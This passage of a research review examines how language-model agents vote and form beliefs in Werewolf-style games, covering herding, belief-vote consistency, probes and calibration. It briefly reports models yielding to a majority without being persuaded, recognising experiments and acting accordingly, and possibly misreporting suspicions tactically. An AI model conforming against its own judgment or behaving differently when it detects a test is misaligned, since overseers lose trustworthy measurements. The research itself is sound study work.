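The table shows how often each model gave in and how often the original link, such as "Spain", then appeared in the top 100. The last two columns give the difference from the unrelated item in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers hid the model's first answer before it answered again.

| Model | Gave in | Original link still present | Same, first answer hidden |
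|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 25 |

In three of the models, the original link was still clearly present in many cases where the model had given the majority's answer. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to have lost the link, but it reappeared when the researchers hid the model's first answer. A weak trace of the link is therefore poor evidence that a model's belief has changed. The trace also almost disappeared in three of the four models when a coordinator ordered them to state a wrong answer, although nobody had given them a reason to believe it.

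Ni and Zou also artificially strengthened the original link in models that had given in. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated link. This had no such effect in the other two models. Ni and Zou treated these tests as exploratory.

These results are consistent with some models going along with the majority without being persuaded, but they don't prove it. Ni and Zou call the trace a represented premise, not a belief. A model might represent Spain because the question leads there, regardless of which answer it now favours. The models that gave in also tended to represent a link that fitted the majority's answer. Researchers can look for a chain of reasoning in factual questions, whereas a suspicion in Werewolf may rest on many small clues.

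### Does herding disappear in conversation?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) casts doubt on much of this research. It audits 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and argues that many of the reported effects come from how researchers set up the experiments. It also reports new versions of five experiments, including the one by Cho and colleagues.

In the original setup, the prompt told the model which answers the other agents chose. In the new version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to work out the others' opinions from what they said. It changed its answer less often in the new version, and in some configurations the herding disappeared.

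The overall reduction was moderate. In the audit, the odds of changing an answer were 1.54 times as high in the original set-up as in the discussion. At that ratio, a model that changed its answer on 48% of questions in the original set-up would do so on about 37% in the discussion.

The audit also suggests that models recognize famous conformity experiments and act accordingly. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, identified the purpose of a simulation from its instructions 65% of the time. This is a serious problem for experiments like the fruit vote, which closely resembles a textbook study of conformity. It matters less in Werewolf, because players are supposed to know what game they are playing.

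The audit is mainly about whether language models can stand in for people, and it explicitly leaves out studies of how groups of AI systems behave in their own right. A finding that a model changes its vote when it sees a list of other votes still holds for that model, even if people would behave differently. But the audit does call into question whether a rate measured with such a list also applies to a conversation.

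Werewolf players can talk before they vote, as in the round-table version, but they may also see a list of votes or hear several players announce theirs. Discussion and exposure to others' votes could produce different amounts of bandwagoning in the same game. The effect may be smaller in discussion simply because the majority is less obvious when a model has to work out who agrees with whom.

Interaction does not always remove herding, either. The calls to vote in Survivor and Dead Last were part of live conversations, and 65% of the other players' votes still followed them. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues and by Hashemi and colleagues, other agents, not the researchers, produced the visible votes and recommendations. So models do follow one another when they interact, at least in tasks without hidden roles. But how often they do so varies too widely to estimate bandwagoning in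 Werewolf from a flip rate measured on a quiz.

### How to separate persuasion from going along

Researchers can learn more by asking for a player's beliefs before and after each message or vote. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* measures beliefs before and after a single accusation, and the same method could show whether a model treats repetition as new evidence.

In the earlier example, A's accusation raised the observer's probability that D is a werewolf from 1/3 to 1/2, which doubled the odds. If E then says only "I agree with A", the observer has learned little about D and should stay close to 1/2. An observer that treats E's remark as a second independent accusation will double the odds again, to reach 2/3. Comparing the shift after a repeated accusation with the shift after a new one would show how much the model double-counts.

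Foaster's record of voting intentions helps researchers find when a player changed its intended vote. A villager that switches from A to C after a seer reports a night check has probably responded to evidence. If it switches after a speech that only announces another vote for C, bandwagoning is more likely. Researchers also need the villager's role beliefs to tell whether it now suspects C or just plans to join the others.

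Asking for beliefs can itself change how much a model follows the group. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on only 8% of questions when it could see its own first answer, but on 89% when the researchers hid that answer. A villager that has just written down that it suspects A may likewise be more likely to vote for A. (Llama-3.1-8B changed in the other direction, from 90% to 71%, so the effect is hard to predict.)

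*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* uses Werewolf prompts that ask for a belief and a vote at the same stage. Researchers can compare the two answers to look for players who vote against their own suspicions, but stating the belief may make such votes rarer. To avoid this, researchers can pause the game, ask a copy of the model for its belief, and then discard the copy, so that the player in the game never sees the question or the answer.

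Researchers can also use copies to test public pressure directly, by replaying the same discussion with one copy voting openly and another by secret ballot. The table applies this test to a villager that suspected A before anyone voted or announced a vote, then openly voted for C along with the others.

| Top suspect after learning of the others' votes | Vote in a secret ballot | Most likely explanation |
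|---|---|---|
| C | C | It took the others' votes as evidence |
| A | A | It went along because its vote was public |
| A | C | It joined the others to affect the result |
| C | A | Its answers are unstable |

A secret ballot separates voting to break a tie from going along in public, because a tie-breaking vote works just as well in secret. However, it doesn't separate fear of disapproval from fear of the werewolves, since secrecy protects the villager from both. A seer that votes with the crowd to hide its role would also look like a conformist, which is another reason to study ordinary villagers separately. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers need to repeat both the public and secret votes many times before interpreting a difference between them.

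A simultaneous ballot, such as the one in Mini-Mafia, keeps the votes from starting a cascade because nobody can see the other votes before casting their own. However, players can still say during the discussion how they plan to vote, so researchers who want to rule out copying have to collect votes or beliefs before anyone does so.

When a game requires players to vote in turn, researchers can randomize the order. The first voter can't copy anyone's vote, so that voter's accuracy best shows what a player can work out from the discussion. In the cascade example, accuracy rises from 67% for the first voter to 77% for the fifth, and the 10-point difference comes entirely from other people's clues. If werewolves vote early and mislead the rest, accuracy might instead fall from each voter to the next.

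Researchers can also change the votes that a player sees and keep everything else the same. Suppose they show half the copies of a model two earlier votes for A, and the other half two earlier votes for C. If 40% of the first group and 70% of the second vote for C, the visible votes have raised the share voting for C by 30 percentage points. Asking further copies for their role beliefs would show how much of this shift came from a change in suspicion. If the average probability that C is a werewolf is the same in both groups, the visible votes changed how the model voted without changing its suspicion of C.

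## What do studies that record both votes and beliefs find?

When researchers know whom a player suspected most and whom it voted for, they can sort its votes into four groups.

| | Vote names the top suspect | Vote names someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Top suspect is a werewolf | Correct vote | Wrong vote, unless it hits another werewolf |
| Top suspect is innocent | Wrong vote | Wrong vote, unless it happens to hit a werewolf |

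Two models can have the same vote accuracy and fail for opposite reasons. In this made-up example, Models X and Y each cast 100 votes as ordinary villagers.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect right, vote follows | 46 | 42 |
| Suspect right, vote goes elsewhere | 4 (1 correct) | 38 (5 correct) |
| Suspect wrong, vote follows | 44 | 12 |
| Suspect wrong, vote goes elsewhere | 6 (3 correct) | 8 (3 correct) |
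| Top suspect right | 50% | 80% |
| Belief-vote consistency | 90% | 54% |
| Vote accuracy | 50% | 50% |

Model X votes for its top suspect nearly every time, but half its top suspects are innocent. Model Y's top suspect is usually a werewolf, but Y often votes for someone else. If both models always voted for their top suspects, X's vote accuracy would stay at 50% and Y's would rise to 80%. The table doesn't show why Y votes for other players, but it could be hiding a suspicion, joining a bloc or following the majority.

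To fill in the four groups, researchers have to match each vote to a belief, because averages don't show how many votes belong in each group. If a study reports only that players' top suspect was correct 60% of the time and that players voted for that suspect 60% of the time, anywhere from 20% to 60% of votes could have followed a correct suspicion.

### Televised games between people

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called WereBench from more than 80 games of Werewolf on the television programme *Panda Kill*. They then tested 15 language models with a method called WereAlign, which puts a model in the position of the winning side's most valuable player (MVP) at some point in a game and shows it only what was public at that time.

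The model answers two questions about each position: which player it would vote for, and which players are probably on the opposing side. Vote alignment is the share of its votes that match the MVP's. The researchers compare its list of likely opponents with the true roles. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Vote alignment | Opponent inference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.782 | 0.580 |
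| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.364 | 0.496 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 matched the MVP's vote about equally often, but GPT-5 was much better at naming opponents. GPT-5-nano also named opponents somewhat more accurately than DeepSeek-R1, although it matched far fewer votes. This may be because a vote needs only one name. A model can often match a good player's vote by picking whoever the group is already attacking, without working out who the other opponents are.

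Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between vote and inference scores is 0.59, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, with many exceptions. The largest is DeepSeek-R1, which ranks fourth on votes and twelfth on inference. Without it, the correlation is 0.70. These estimates are imprecise because there are so few models, and the 95% interval for the full set runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.85.

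The vote scores are also uncertain. All 15 are multiples of 1/165, and each model answered every question five times, which suggests the scores are based on only 33 voting questions. The margin of error for a score near 0.6 would then be about 17 percentage points either way. The standard deviations in the paper are mostly between 0.02 and 0.07, but they measure only how much a model's answers vary when it sees the same positions again.

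Vote alignment measures whether a model votes as the MVP did, rather than whether its vote is correct. Like Bauer's comparison with expert players, it relies on another player's vote, which may have been a mistake. Song and colleagues chose vote alignment because good players sometimes vote against their own suspicions to mislead others. The MVP can also be a werewolf, as in one of their paper's sample questions, and a model then scores well by voting as a successful deceiver did.

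The two scores can't be compared with each other either, because random guessing does better on one than on the other. With nine players alive, a random vote would match the MVP's vote one time in eight. If three of the other eight players are werewolves, a villager who names three at random will be right about three times in eight. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's scores of 0.782 for votes and 0.580 for roles therefore don't show that it votes better than it judges roles.

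The models listed names without probabilities, so their votes can't be compared with a top suspect. Researchers could still check whether each model voted for someone on its own list, which would be a loose test of consistency between beliefs and votes. Even then, the votes would be hypothetical. The result doesn't affect the model and nobody can retaliate against it, so it has less reason to vote strategically than a player in a live game.

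Song and colleagues also replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries. This raised a combined score for votes and inferences by 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.3% for GPT-5. Some models may therefore be swayed by how players argue as well as by what they report. Because the score combines both tasks, it doesn't show whether the speeches had led the models to wrong inferences or only to wrong votes.

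### An outside tracker in 1,080 games

Gao and colleagues recorded beliefs and actions during live play. One DeepSeek chat model played every role in 1,080 nine-player games, each with three werewolves, a seer, a witch, a hunter and three villagers. For each player, a rule-based program kept a table of how likely the others were to hold each role, based only on what that player could know. In some versions of the experiment, players saw a summary of this table.

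The main version of the program adds a number to the log odds of a role after each event:

change = weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of its source

As a made-up example, suppose a villager's table gives D a 3/8 chance of being a werewolf, and A claims to be a seer who has caught D. If the weight and direction are both 1, D's chance rises to 55% when A's credibility is 0.7, but only to 42% when it is 0.2. Gao and colleagues set the actual values by hand and do not claim that the resulting probabilities are calibrated.

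The logged beliefs are the tracker's, so if a player privately suspects C and sincerely votes for C while the tracker ranks A as the top suspect, the log shows a mismatch. The researchers' "action-belief consistency" therefore measures how often players' actions match the tracker's top suspicion.

The table groups the results by who could see the tracker's beliefs. "Separation" is the average werewolf probability that the tracker gives to actual werewolves minus the average it gives to everyone else.

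| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Top suspect right | Separation | Action matches top suspect | Majority side won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | – | – | – | 20.5% |
| Everyone | 200 | 68.6% | 0.356 | 20.7% | 39.0% |
| Majority side only | 150 | 49.3% | 0.043 | 37.0% | 25.3% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 89.9% | 0.803 | 9.2% | 31.3% |

The 68.6% overstates detection because it includes the werewolves. A werewolf knows its partners, so its table puts one of them at the top without any detection. The figure for werewolves is probably below 100% because the last surviving werewolf has no partner left to name. Werewolves also rarely act against a partner, which lowers the consistency figure. An even mix of the last two rows would give a correct top suspect 69.6% of the time and a match 23.1% of the time, close to the results when everyone saw the beliefs.

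The tracker's Brier score of 0.160 is pooled in the same way, so it is no evidence that the tracker helped anyone detect deception. The score is better than the 0.234 of a villager who gives each of the eight others a 3/8 chance of being a werewolf, but worse than the 0.117 average of an even mix of such villagers and werewolves who know every role.

The row for the majority side is more informative. Gao and colleagues compare its 49.3% with a chance rate of about 37.5%, since three of the eight other players are werewolves. But chance rises to 43% once the werewolves have killed an innocent player, and the 49.3% also includes seers who have checked someone at night, so the tracker's advantage over guessing from public information may be very small.

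These averages don't show how many actions fall into each of the four groups. The top suspect was correct 49.3% of the time and the action matched the top suspect 37.0% of the time, so the share of actions that followed a correct suspicion could be anything from zero to 37.0%. The figures also include targeted actions other than votes. Gao and colleagues distinguish harmful, justified and strategic departures from the tracker's advice, but leave classifying them on a large scale to future work.

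### Why a mismatch may cost nothing

A separation of 0.043 means that the majority side's tables gave werewolves a probability only about four percentage points higher than they gave innocent players. When the probabilities are this close, voting for someone other than the top suspect is hardly a mistake.

Suppose three werewolves remain among seven other players, and the tracker puts the players' chances of being a werewolf at 46%, 45%, 44%, 43%, 42%, 40% and 40%. A vote for the second player is only one percentage point less likely to hit a werewolf than a vote for the first, so even a weak clue that the tracker missed, such as an odd remark, would justify choosing the second. If the top two chances were 80% and 50%, the difference would be 30 points, and choosing the second player would require a much better reason.

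Belief-vote consistency treats these two votes alike. Reporting the average gap between the probability a voter assigns to their top suspect and the probability they assign to the player they vote for would help. The gap is zero for a sincere vote, small when the voter suspects everyone about equally, and large when the voter strongly suspects one player but votes for another.

Consistency also has to be compared with its own chance rate. A villager choosing at random among seven players would name the top suspect 14% of the time. The majority side's 37.0% is well above this, so its players' votes were related to the tracker's suspicions, although the players may have reached the same suspicions by themselves.

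Gao and colleagues tested whether players would do better if they followed the tracker more closely. They ran 80 games with the usual instructions and 80 with a prompt that more strongly urged players to act on the tracker's top suspect. Consistency rose only from 25.0% to 28.0%, and the majority side's share of wins fell from 41.2% to 36.2%. With so few games, the margin of error on that five-point drop is about 15 points.

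The test doesn't show whether following the tracker helps, because the stronger prompt barely changed how often players followed it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the rule may work only when the tracker is confident, which it often isn't. They argue that how strongly players are told to follow the tracker should depend on its confidence, because players who follow a table of nearly equal probabilities treat weak evidence as certain.

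### More wins without clearer votes

Showing everyone the tracker's beliefs raised the majority side's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0% across 200 pairs of games, with both games in each pair using the same random seed. In 58 pairs, the majority side won only the game where the beliefs were shown, and in 21 pairs it won only the game where they weren't. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

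These win rates don't show that the tracker's beliefs helped villagers find werewolves. The majority side won more often when only the werewolves saw the beliefs (31.3%) than when only the majority side did (25.3%), and better detection by villagers can't explain the 31.3% rate. The extra text may have changed how the werewolves played. The games without beliefs also used a prompt written for players who have them, with the contents removed, which may have put those players at a disadvantage.

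Gao and colleagues therefore leave the cause open. They propose giving players shuffled beliefs, which would keep the prompt's format but remove the information. If wins stayed high, the content of the beliefs would not be the reason.

Beliefs might also affect play by leading players not to act. Witches without the tracker's beliefs used poison in 29 of 200 games and hit an innocent player 22 times, while witches given those beliefs used it in 11 games and hit an innocent player four times. Each group poisoned seven werewolves, so the whole improvement came from using poison less often. A measure based only on whether an action targets the top suspect misses this effect, and would also miss a villager's decision to abstain because nobody looks suspicious enough.

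### An Avalon player that votes by rule

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) designed an agent, GRAIL, whose votes mostly follow its beliefs. GRAIL plays a good role in six-player Avalon with two evil players and no special roles. A probabilistic model estimates which players are likely to be evil, and a language model reads and writes the chat. GRAIL approves a team only if it rates every member as more likely to be good than evil.

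The probabilistic model was trained on more than 100,000 old games, recorded without their chat, to relate teams, votes and mission results to players' roles. It also enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. The language model takes the chat as input and outputs whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. The researchers turn this output into a small adjustment because they don't trust language models to produce good numbers.

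Recording GRAIL's beliefs separately from its votes made it possible to see what the chat contributed, which votes alone would not have shown. In 13 five-round games against other agents, GRAIL's beliefs were confident and accurate by round three when it used the chat, but only by round four or five when it didn't.

GRAIL computes its belief about each player by comparing the single most likely set of roles in which that player is evil with the most likely set in which the player is good, so its beliefs aren't ordinary probabilities. Suppose the evil pair is A and B with probability 30%, C and D with 25%, C and E with 25%, or D and E with 20%. C is more likely to be evil (50%) than A (30%). But GRAIL would suspect A more, because the most likely set in which A is evil (30%) is more probable than the most likely set in which A is good (25%), while for C those figures are 25% and 30%. The top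 suspect can therefore depend on how a program summarizes its beliefs.

Rahimirad and colleagues score each vote on a team as a prediction of whether the team contains an evil player. This makes sense for GRAIL, because its votes follow from its beliefs, but it works for people and ordinary language models only if they vote sincerely.

A vote can misrepresent a player's beliefs even when it is based on them. A good player with no evidence should give each of the five others a 60% chance of being good. A rule that approves a team if each member is probably good would therefore approve any two of them, but such a pair includes at least one evil player 70% of the time. The vote would usually count as a wrong prediction, even though the beliefs behind it were reasonable.

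Some versions of GRAIL formed beliefs only from the language model's reading of the chat. The one using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.74 on belief accuracy (F1) and won 18% of 40 games, while the full system scored 0.75 and won 72%. Both used the same voting rule, so similar belief scores can go with very different win rates even when nobody votes strategically. One possible reason is that F1 ignores how confident the agent was in its beliefs.

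In one study, two human evil players faced a good side of one human and three agents. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL agents, compared with 4 of 15 with agents built on OpenAI's o4-mini (p = 0.054). GRAIL also voted on teams more accurately than its human teammates did. The humans may have been worse at spotting evil players, or they may have approved some doubtful teams for tactical reasons. The study recorded only GRAIL's beliefs, so it is not possible to tell from the votes which explanation is right.

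### Training on private suspicions

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes small open models trained with rewards for what they did in games. At selected points, a player privately lists its suspects or guesses roles. The software scores the answer against the truth and also logs everyone's votes.

Rewarding models only for winning did not reliably improve their play, but rewarding them for correct suspicions made their suspicions more accurate. In one run, rewarding correct suspicions raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 for naming werewolves from about 0.34 to 0.75 on the third day of a game, but only from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day, when it had less information.

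Rewarding only wins did work for Avalon's assassin, the evil player who tries to name Merlin at the end of the game. The assassin's decisive move is to state a belief about who Merlin is, so a reward for winning largely rewards a correct belief.

Asking for beliefs may affect who wins, as well as how far a model follows the group. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues gave majority-side players in Werewolf different instructions. With Qwen3-4B, the majority side won 21% of games without extra instructions, 30% when players had to state their suspicions, 12% when they only had to plan how to influence others, and 34% when they had to do both. For all five models tested, the majority side won more often when players stated their suspicions, by 1 to 9 percentage points.

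The researchers then trained the whole majority side together, rewarding it for accurate suspicions, for influencing other players' votes and for events such as voting out a werewolf. In nine-player Werewolf, the majority's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Its suspicions became more accurate early in training, but their accuracy then rose less steadily than the win rate, so better coordination may have produced some of the later wins.

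After training, the side played 100 games against each of nine other models. The F1 of its suspicions ranged from 0.523 against Kimi-K2.5 to 0.643 against Qwen3.7-Max, and the share of werewolves it voted out ranged from 62.1% to 90.8%. Across the nine opponents, the rank correlation between F1 and the share voted out is 0.93, much higher than in WereBench.

However, this correlation comes from one trained model facing many opponents, while WereBench compares many models in the same positions. Werewolves who hide well will lower both the accuracy of suspicions and the number of correct eliminations, so the two figures can move together even if individual players often vote against their own suspicions. The training also rewarded both accurate suspicions and correct eliminations, so the result may not hold for models without that training.

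Zhang and colleagues also trained a player that knows who the werewolf is and tries to draw votes towards someone else. The share of votes for its chosen target rose for all five models they trained. But the measure counts only votes, so it doesn't distinguish voters who were persuaded from voters who went along.

The study judges belief-vote consistency only indirectly, through ratings of complete games. Raters saw the players' private beliefs and considered, among other things, whether the players' speech and votes matched those beliefs. Average ratings for strategic correctness rose from 1.21 to 2.38 out of 5 after training. This score combines consistency with the quality of decisions, so a player with a good reason to vote contrary to its suspicions could still get a high rating.

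The ratings also warrant some caution. The paper describes the raters as people, but one of its checks removes games in which Qwen3.7-Plus "also served" as the opponent, which suggests this model did some of the rating. Parts of the paper also appear unfinished, since it calls one of its training curves a placeholder.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of the studies reviewed here scores elicited probabilities with a proper scoring rule and compares them with votes by the same players in the same games. Gao and colleagues use a Brier score, but they apply it to a program's beliefs. Song and colleagues ask one model, which isn't playing, for both a vote and a list of opponents, but not for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues record players' private suspicions in live games, but they score lists of names and guessed roles rather than probabilities.

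None of these studies measured how often a language model correctly identifies a werewolf and then votes for someone else. Researchers could make a first estimate from the logs that Zhang and colleagues collected, by checking whether each villager voted for a player on its own list of suspects and whether that player was a werewolf. Measuring how strongly the villagers held those suspicions would require new games in which villagers state probabilities before each vote.

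## Can a model's stated probabilities be taken as its beliefs?

Comparing votes with stated probabilities only helps if the probabilities reflect what the player believed when it voted, and they may not. A model may hold information that it doesn't report, and its numbers may be inaccurate or inconsistent. Being asked may change how the model plays, or the model may treat the question as part of the game and answer tactically. It may also have no incentive to score well.

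### Models may know more than they report

Researchers can look for a belief in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model about it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They recorded each model's activity just before it chose a move, then trained a linear probe to predict something hidden from the model, such as an opponent's card. A linear probe is a simple classifier that only weights and adds up the numbers that make up the activity. The researchers tested the probes on new games and compared their predictions with the models' answers to direct questions.

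The models played three kinds of game. In the simplest, a model and its opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The prompt lists the payoffs, and the opponent chooses each action with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds. The second game is three-player poker with 20 cards. The third is the hidden-role game Chameleon, played by four copies of a model. Three of them know a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue before they vote on who doesn't know it.

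The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five comparisons, which were predicting the opponent's probabilities, the game's Nash equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The models' answers were more accurate only for the secret word. This exception is hard to interpret because the researchers did not train a probe for the secret word. Instead, they measured how closely the chameleon's internal activity matched the model's own representation of each candidate word.

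The chameleon's identity is the closest of the five to a role belief in Werewolf. The result suggests that a model can name the wrong suspect even when its internal activity contains information that points to the right one. So a poor Brier score might partly reflect poor reporting.

However, the probe was trained on the correct answers to about 760 Chameleon games, and the model was not. The probe may have learned how chameleons played by that model tend to give themselves away, and so done some of the detecting itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this in the repeated games by training an equally simple classifier on the information in the prompt. This classifier predicted the Nash equilibrium no better than chance, so the model must have computed something that the probe detected. But it predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did. They report no such check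 for Chameleon.

The comparison also provides little evidence about stated percentages, because the researchers measured whom a model suspected in Chameleon by the probability that it would reply with each player's number. A model that is almost certain to reply "2" might still state only 60% confidence in that answer.

The three models also had to answer immediately. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, gave much more accurate answers in almost all of the tests. Their developers don't give access to the models' internal activity, so researchers can't probe them to find out whether a gap remains. But letting a model think before it states its probabilities is an easy way to reduce the problem.

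### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe shows what researchers can decode from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity in the direction the probe associated with a different opponent. They then checked whether a model's play became more like its play when it actually faced such an opponent.

In the repeated games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The results were close to chance for gpt-oss 20B in poker and for all the models in Chameleon, although the Chameleon test used the weaker, word-based measure. The information the probes detect therefore seems to have only limited influence on the models' choices. Ni and Zou's traces of abandoned answers raise the same doubt, because a model can retain a trace of an answer it no longer acts on.

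Even so, the models could have done better with the information they had. Sobotka and colleagues calculated what a player would earn by always choosing the best action given the probe's estimate of the opponent. This strategy beat the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure covers only the repeated two-action games, not poker or Chameleon, and it includes games where the gain was tiny. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, the gains were large. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent's probabilities scores 100, the model scored 34, and the strategy based on the probe's estimate would have scored about 97.

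The models would also have earned more by acting on their own stated beliefs. These games have no role to hide and no other voters to coordinate with, so tactics can't explain the mismatch. In Werewolf, too, a model that votes to eliminate someone other than its top suspect may sometimes simply be failing to act on its belief. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did better, though less so when it had more actions to choose from. Following its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

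One cause of the failures was a preference for the label A. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. This preference persisted even when the researchers listed B first. Players' names might affect votes in a similar way.

A model can also act well when its belief is hard to find. In one version of the repeated games, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. Neither the probes nor the models' answers identified the type well, yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the best action 94% of the time. It may have based its choice on the record of past moves without working out the opponent's type. A villager might likewise vote well without a clear belief about roles that it could report.

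### How well stated confidence matches the facts

Even if a model reports what it believes, its stated probabilities may be too high or too low. In the Jester games run by Mittal, listeners judged whether each statement was deceptive and gave their confidence from 0 to 1. The table shows how often a verdict of "deceptive" matched the speaker's own label, with the number of verdicts in brackets.

| Stated confidence | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
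|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 27% (15) | – | – |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 24% (193) | 33% (46) | 39% (435) |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 53% (578) | 50% (1,778) | 62% (3,767) |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 97% (782) | 90% (2,282) | 94% (1,276) |
| 0.95 and above | 100% (911) | 99% (725) | – |

The table shows clear overconfidence in the lower ranges, although Mittal describes the models' confidence there as close to the hit rate. When GPT-4.1 was between 50% and 70% sure that a statement was deceptive, it was right only 24% of the time. All three models were also overconfident between 70% and 85%, where Llama placed 69% of its verdicts. Above 85%, their confidence was roughly right or, for GPT-4.1, slightly too low.

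The stated probabilities are still informative, because higher confidence came with a higher hit rate in nearly every case. Researchers could treat a stated confidence of 0.8 from DeepSeek as a probability of about 0.5, and 0.9 as about 0.9, provided they checked the conversion on other games.

Not all of the high hit rates at the top of the table reflect skill at detecting deception, because the listeners included werewolves, who knew that their partner had something to hide. The table also leaves out statements that listeners judged honest, so it doesn't show how many lies they missed. The verdicts are on single statements, so they don't show how well calibrated the listeners' beliefs about roles would be.

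### Answers that change with the question

A stated belief should not depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues renamed the actions in the repeated games, moved information to different places in the prompts and labelled the poker cards with letters instead of numbers. These changes had little effect on the models' average accuracy. This is some evidence that the stated beliefs are stable, but individual answers could have changed without affecting the average.

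*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found less stable answers. The models played the Trust Game, in which the first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Each model played first while role-playing 50 people who differed in age, education, political views and other characteristics. The researchers also asked each model how it expected these characteristics to affect trust, with or without the rules of the game in the prompt.

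Without the rules, Llama 3.1 70B ranked age groups in exactly the opposite order to the amounts it sent when playing people of those ages. With the rules, its ranking largely agreed with the amounts (rank correlation 0.80). The amounts were the same in both comparisons, so only the stated belief had changed. But the rules did not improve the correlation overall. Across nine characteristics, the median stayed at about 0.5 for Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 0.80 to 0.40 for the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B.

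These beliefs were about kinds of people, and the three models date from 2024, but the same check would be easy to run in Werewolf. Researchers could ask copies of a villager how likely A is to be a werewolf, how likely A is to be innocent, and how many of the other players are werewolves. If the answers contradict one another, a single stated percentage is weak evidence of what the model believes. Inferring one hidden number from many answers, as Smolin and Wilder do, would be more reliable, as long as the answers are consistent enough to support one.

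Some methods hide inconsistencies. For the chameleon's identity, Sobotka and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the possible replies to add up to 1, as they should in a game with one chameleon. The rescaling forces this total, so it doesn't show whether the model would have stated percentages that add up correctly.

### Beliefs that react too little

Stated probabilities should also change by the right amount when players learn something new. Suppose a villager thinks there is an even chance that C is a werewolf, then hears two independent clues, each twice as likely if C is a werewolf as if C is innocent. Each clue should double the odds, so the villager's stated probability should rise from 50% to 67% and then to 80%. If its log odds move only half as far as they should, the probability will rise to 59% and then to 67%.

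Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely changes in a model's beliefs followed Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The correlation weakened as games went on, both for stated beliefs and for those decoded by a probe. In poker and Chameleon, the correlation for decoded beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by the third turn. The changes also became smaller than Bayes' rule requires. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stated beliefs in the repeated games, showed a similar but slower decline.

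In Chameleon, the "correct" change in a model's stated probabilities depended on the model's own estimate of how likely each player was to give a particular clue. The measure therefore tests whether a model is self-consistent, and a model that understands the game poorly could still score well. Underreaction could still distort results in Werewolf, where discussions are longer. A model might notice a clue late in the game but barely change its stated probabilities, so researchers should report scores for each day as well as for the whole game.

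### Asking a player or a copy

Stating a belief may change how a player then acts, as experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Ni and Zou suggest. Sobotka and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they wrote a model's decoded belief into its prompt, its choices changed considerably. Its preference for the letter A weakened, but its payoffs did not consistently improve.

To measure how much asking for beliefs changes votes in Werewolf, researchers could ask in half of the games and compare the votes with those in the other half.

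Asking a copy of the player instead, and then discarding the copy, leaves the game unchanged, but the question may lead the copy to work out something the player hadn't considered. The player may have been busy defending itself, while the copy was told to think about everyone's role. The copy's answer would then be better than the belief behind the player's vote, and some votes would seem to contradict a belief the player didn't have.

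Some evidence suggests that models don't invent their answers when asked. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues examined a model's internal activity just before a move, when nobody had asked about its opponent, and could often predict what it would say if asked. They could predict these answers more easily than the truth about the opponent. This is partly expected, since the same network produces both the answer and the move, but it suggests that the two draw on similar information.

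A copy also inherits the player's role and goals, so it may answer tactically. A werewolf that treats the question as part of the game might name an innocent player. An ordinary villager has less reason to lie, but it might hedge if it thinks others will see its answer.

Mittal's games suggest that models don't always stay in character when asked in private. Werewolves labelled between 91% and 100% of their own statements as deceptive, depending on the model and condition. However, the prompt asked them to analyse their "own deception", which encouraged them to report some. A model that admits to lying may also still misreport whom it suspects.

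A stricter test would be to ask copies of the werewolves who the werewolves are. They know the answer, so if they got it wrong, they would be either pretending or confused. Researchers could then tell other copies that the game is paused and that no player will see their answers. If this made the werewolves' answers more accurate, some of the errors were probably tactical, and researchers should tell the villagers the same thing.

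Researchers can also avoid asking anyone in the game. The table compares the three methods.

| Who answers | What they know | Can the question affect the game? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
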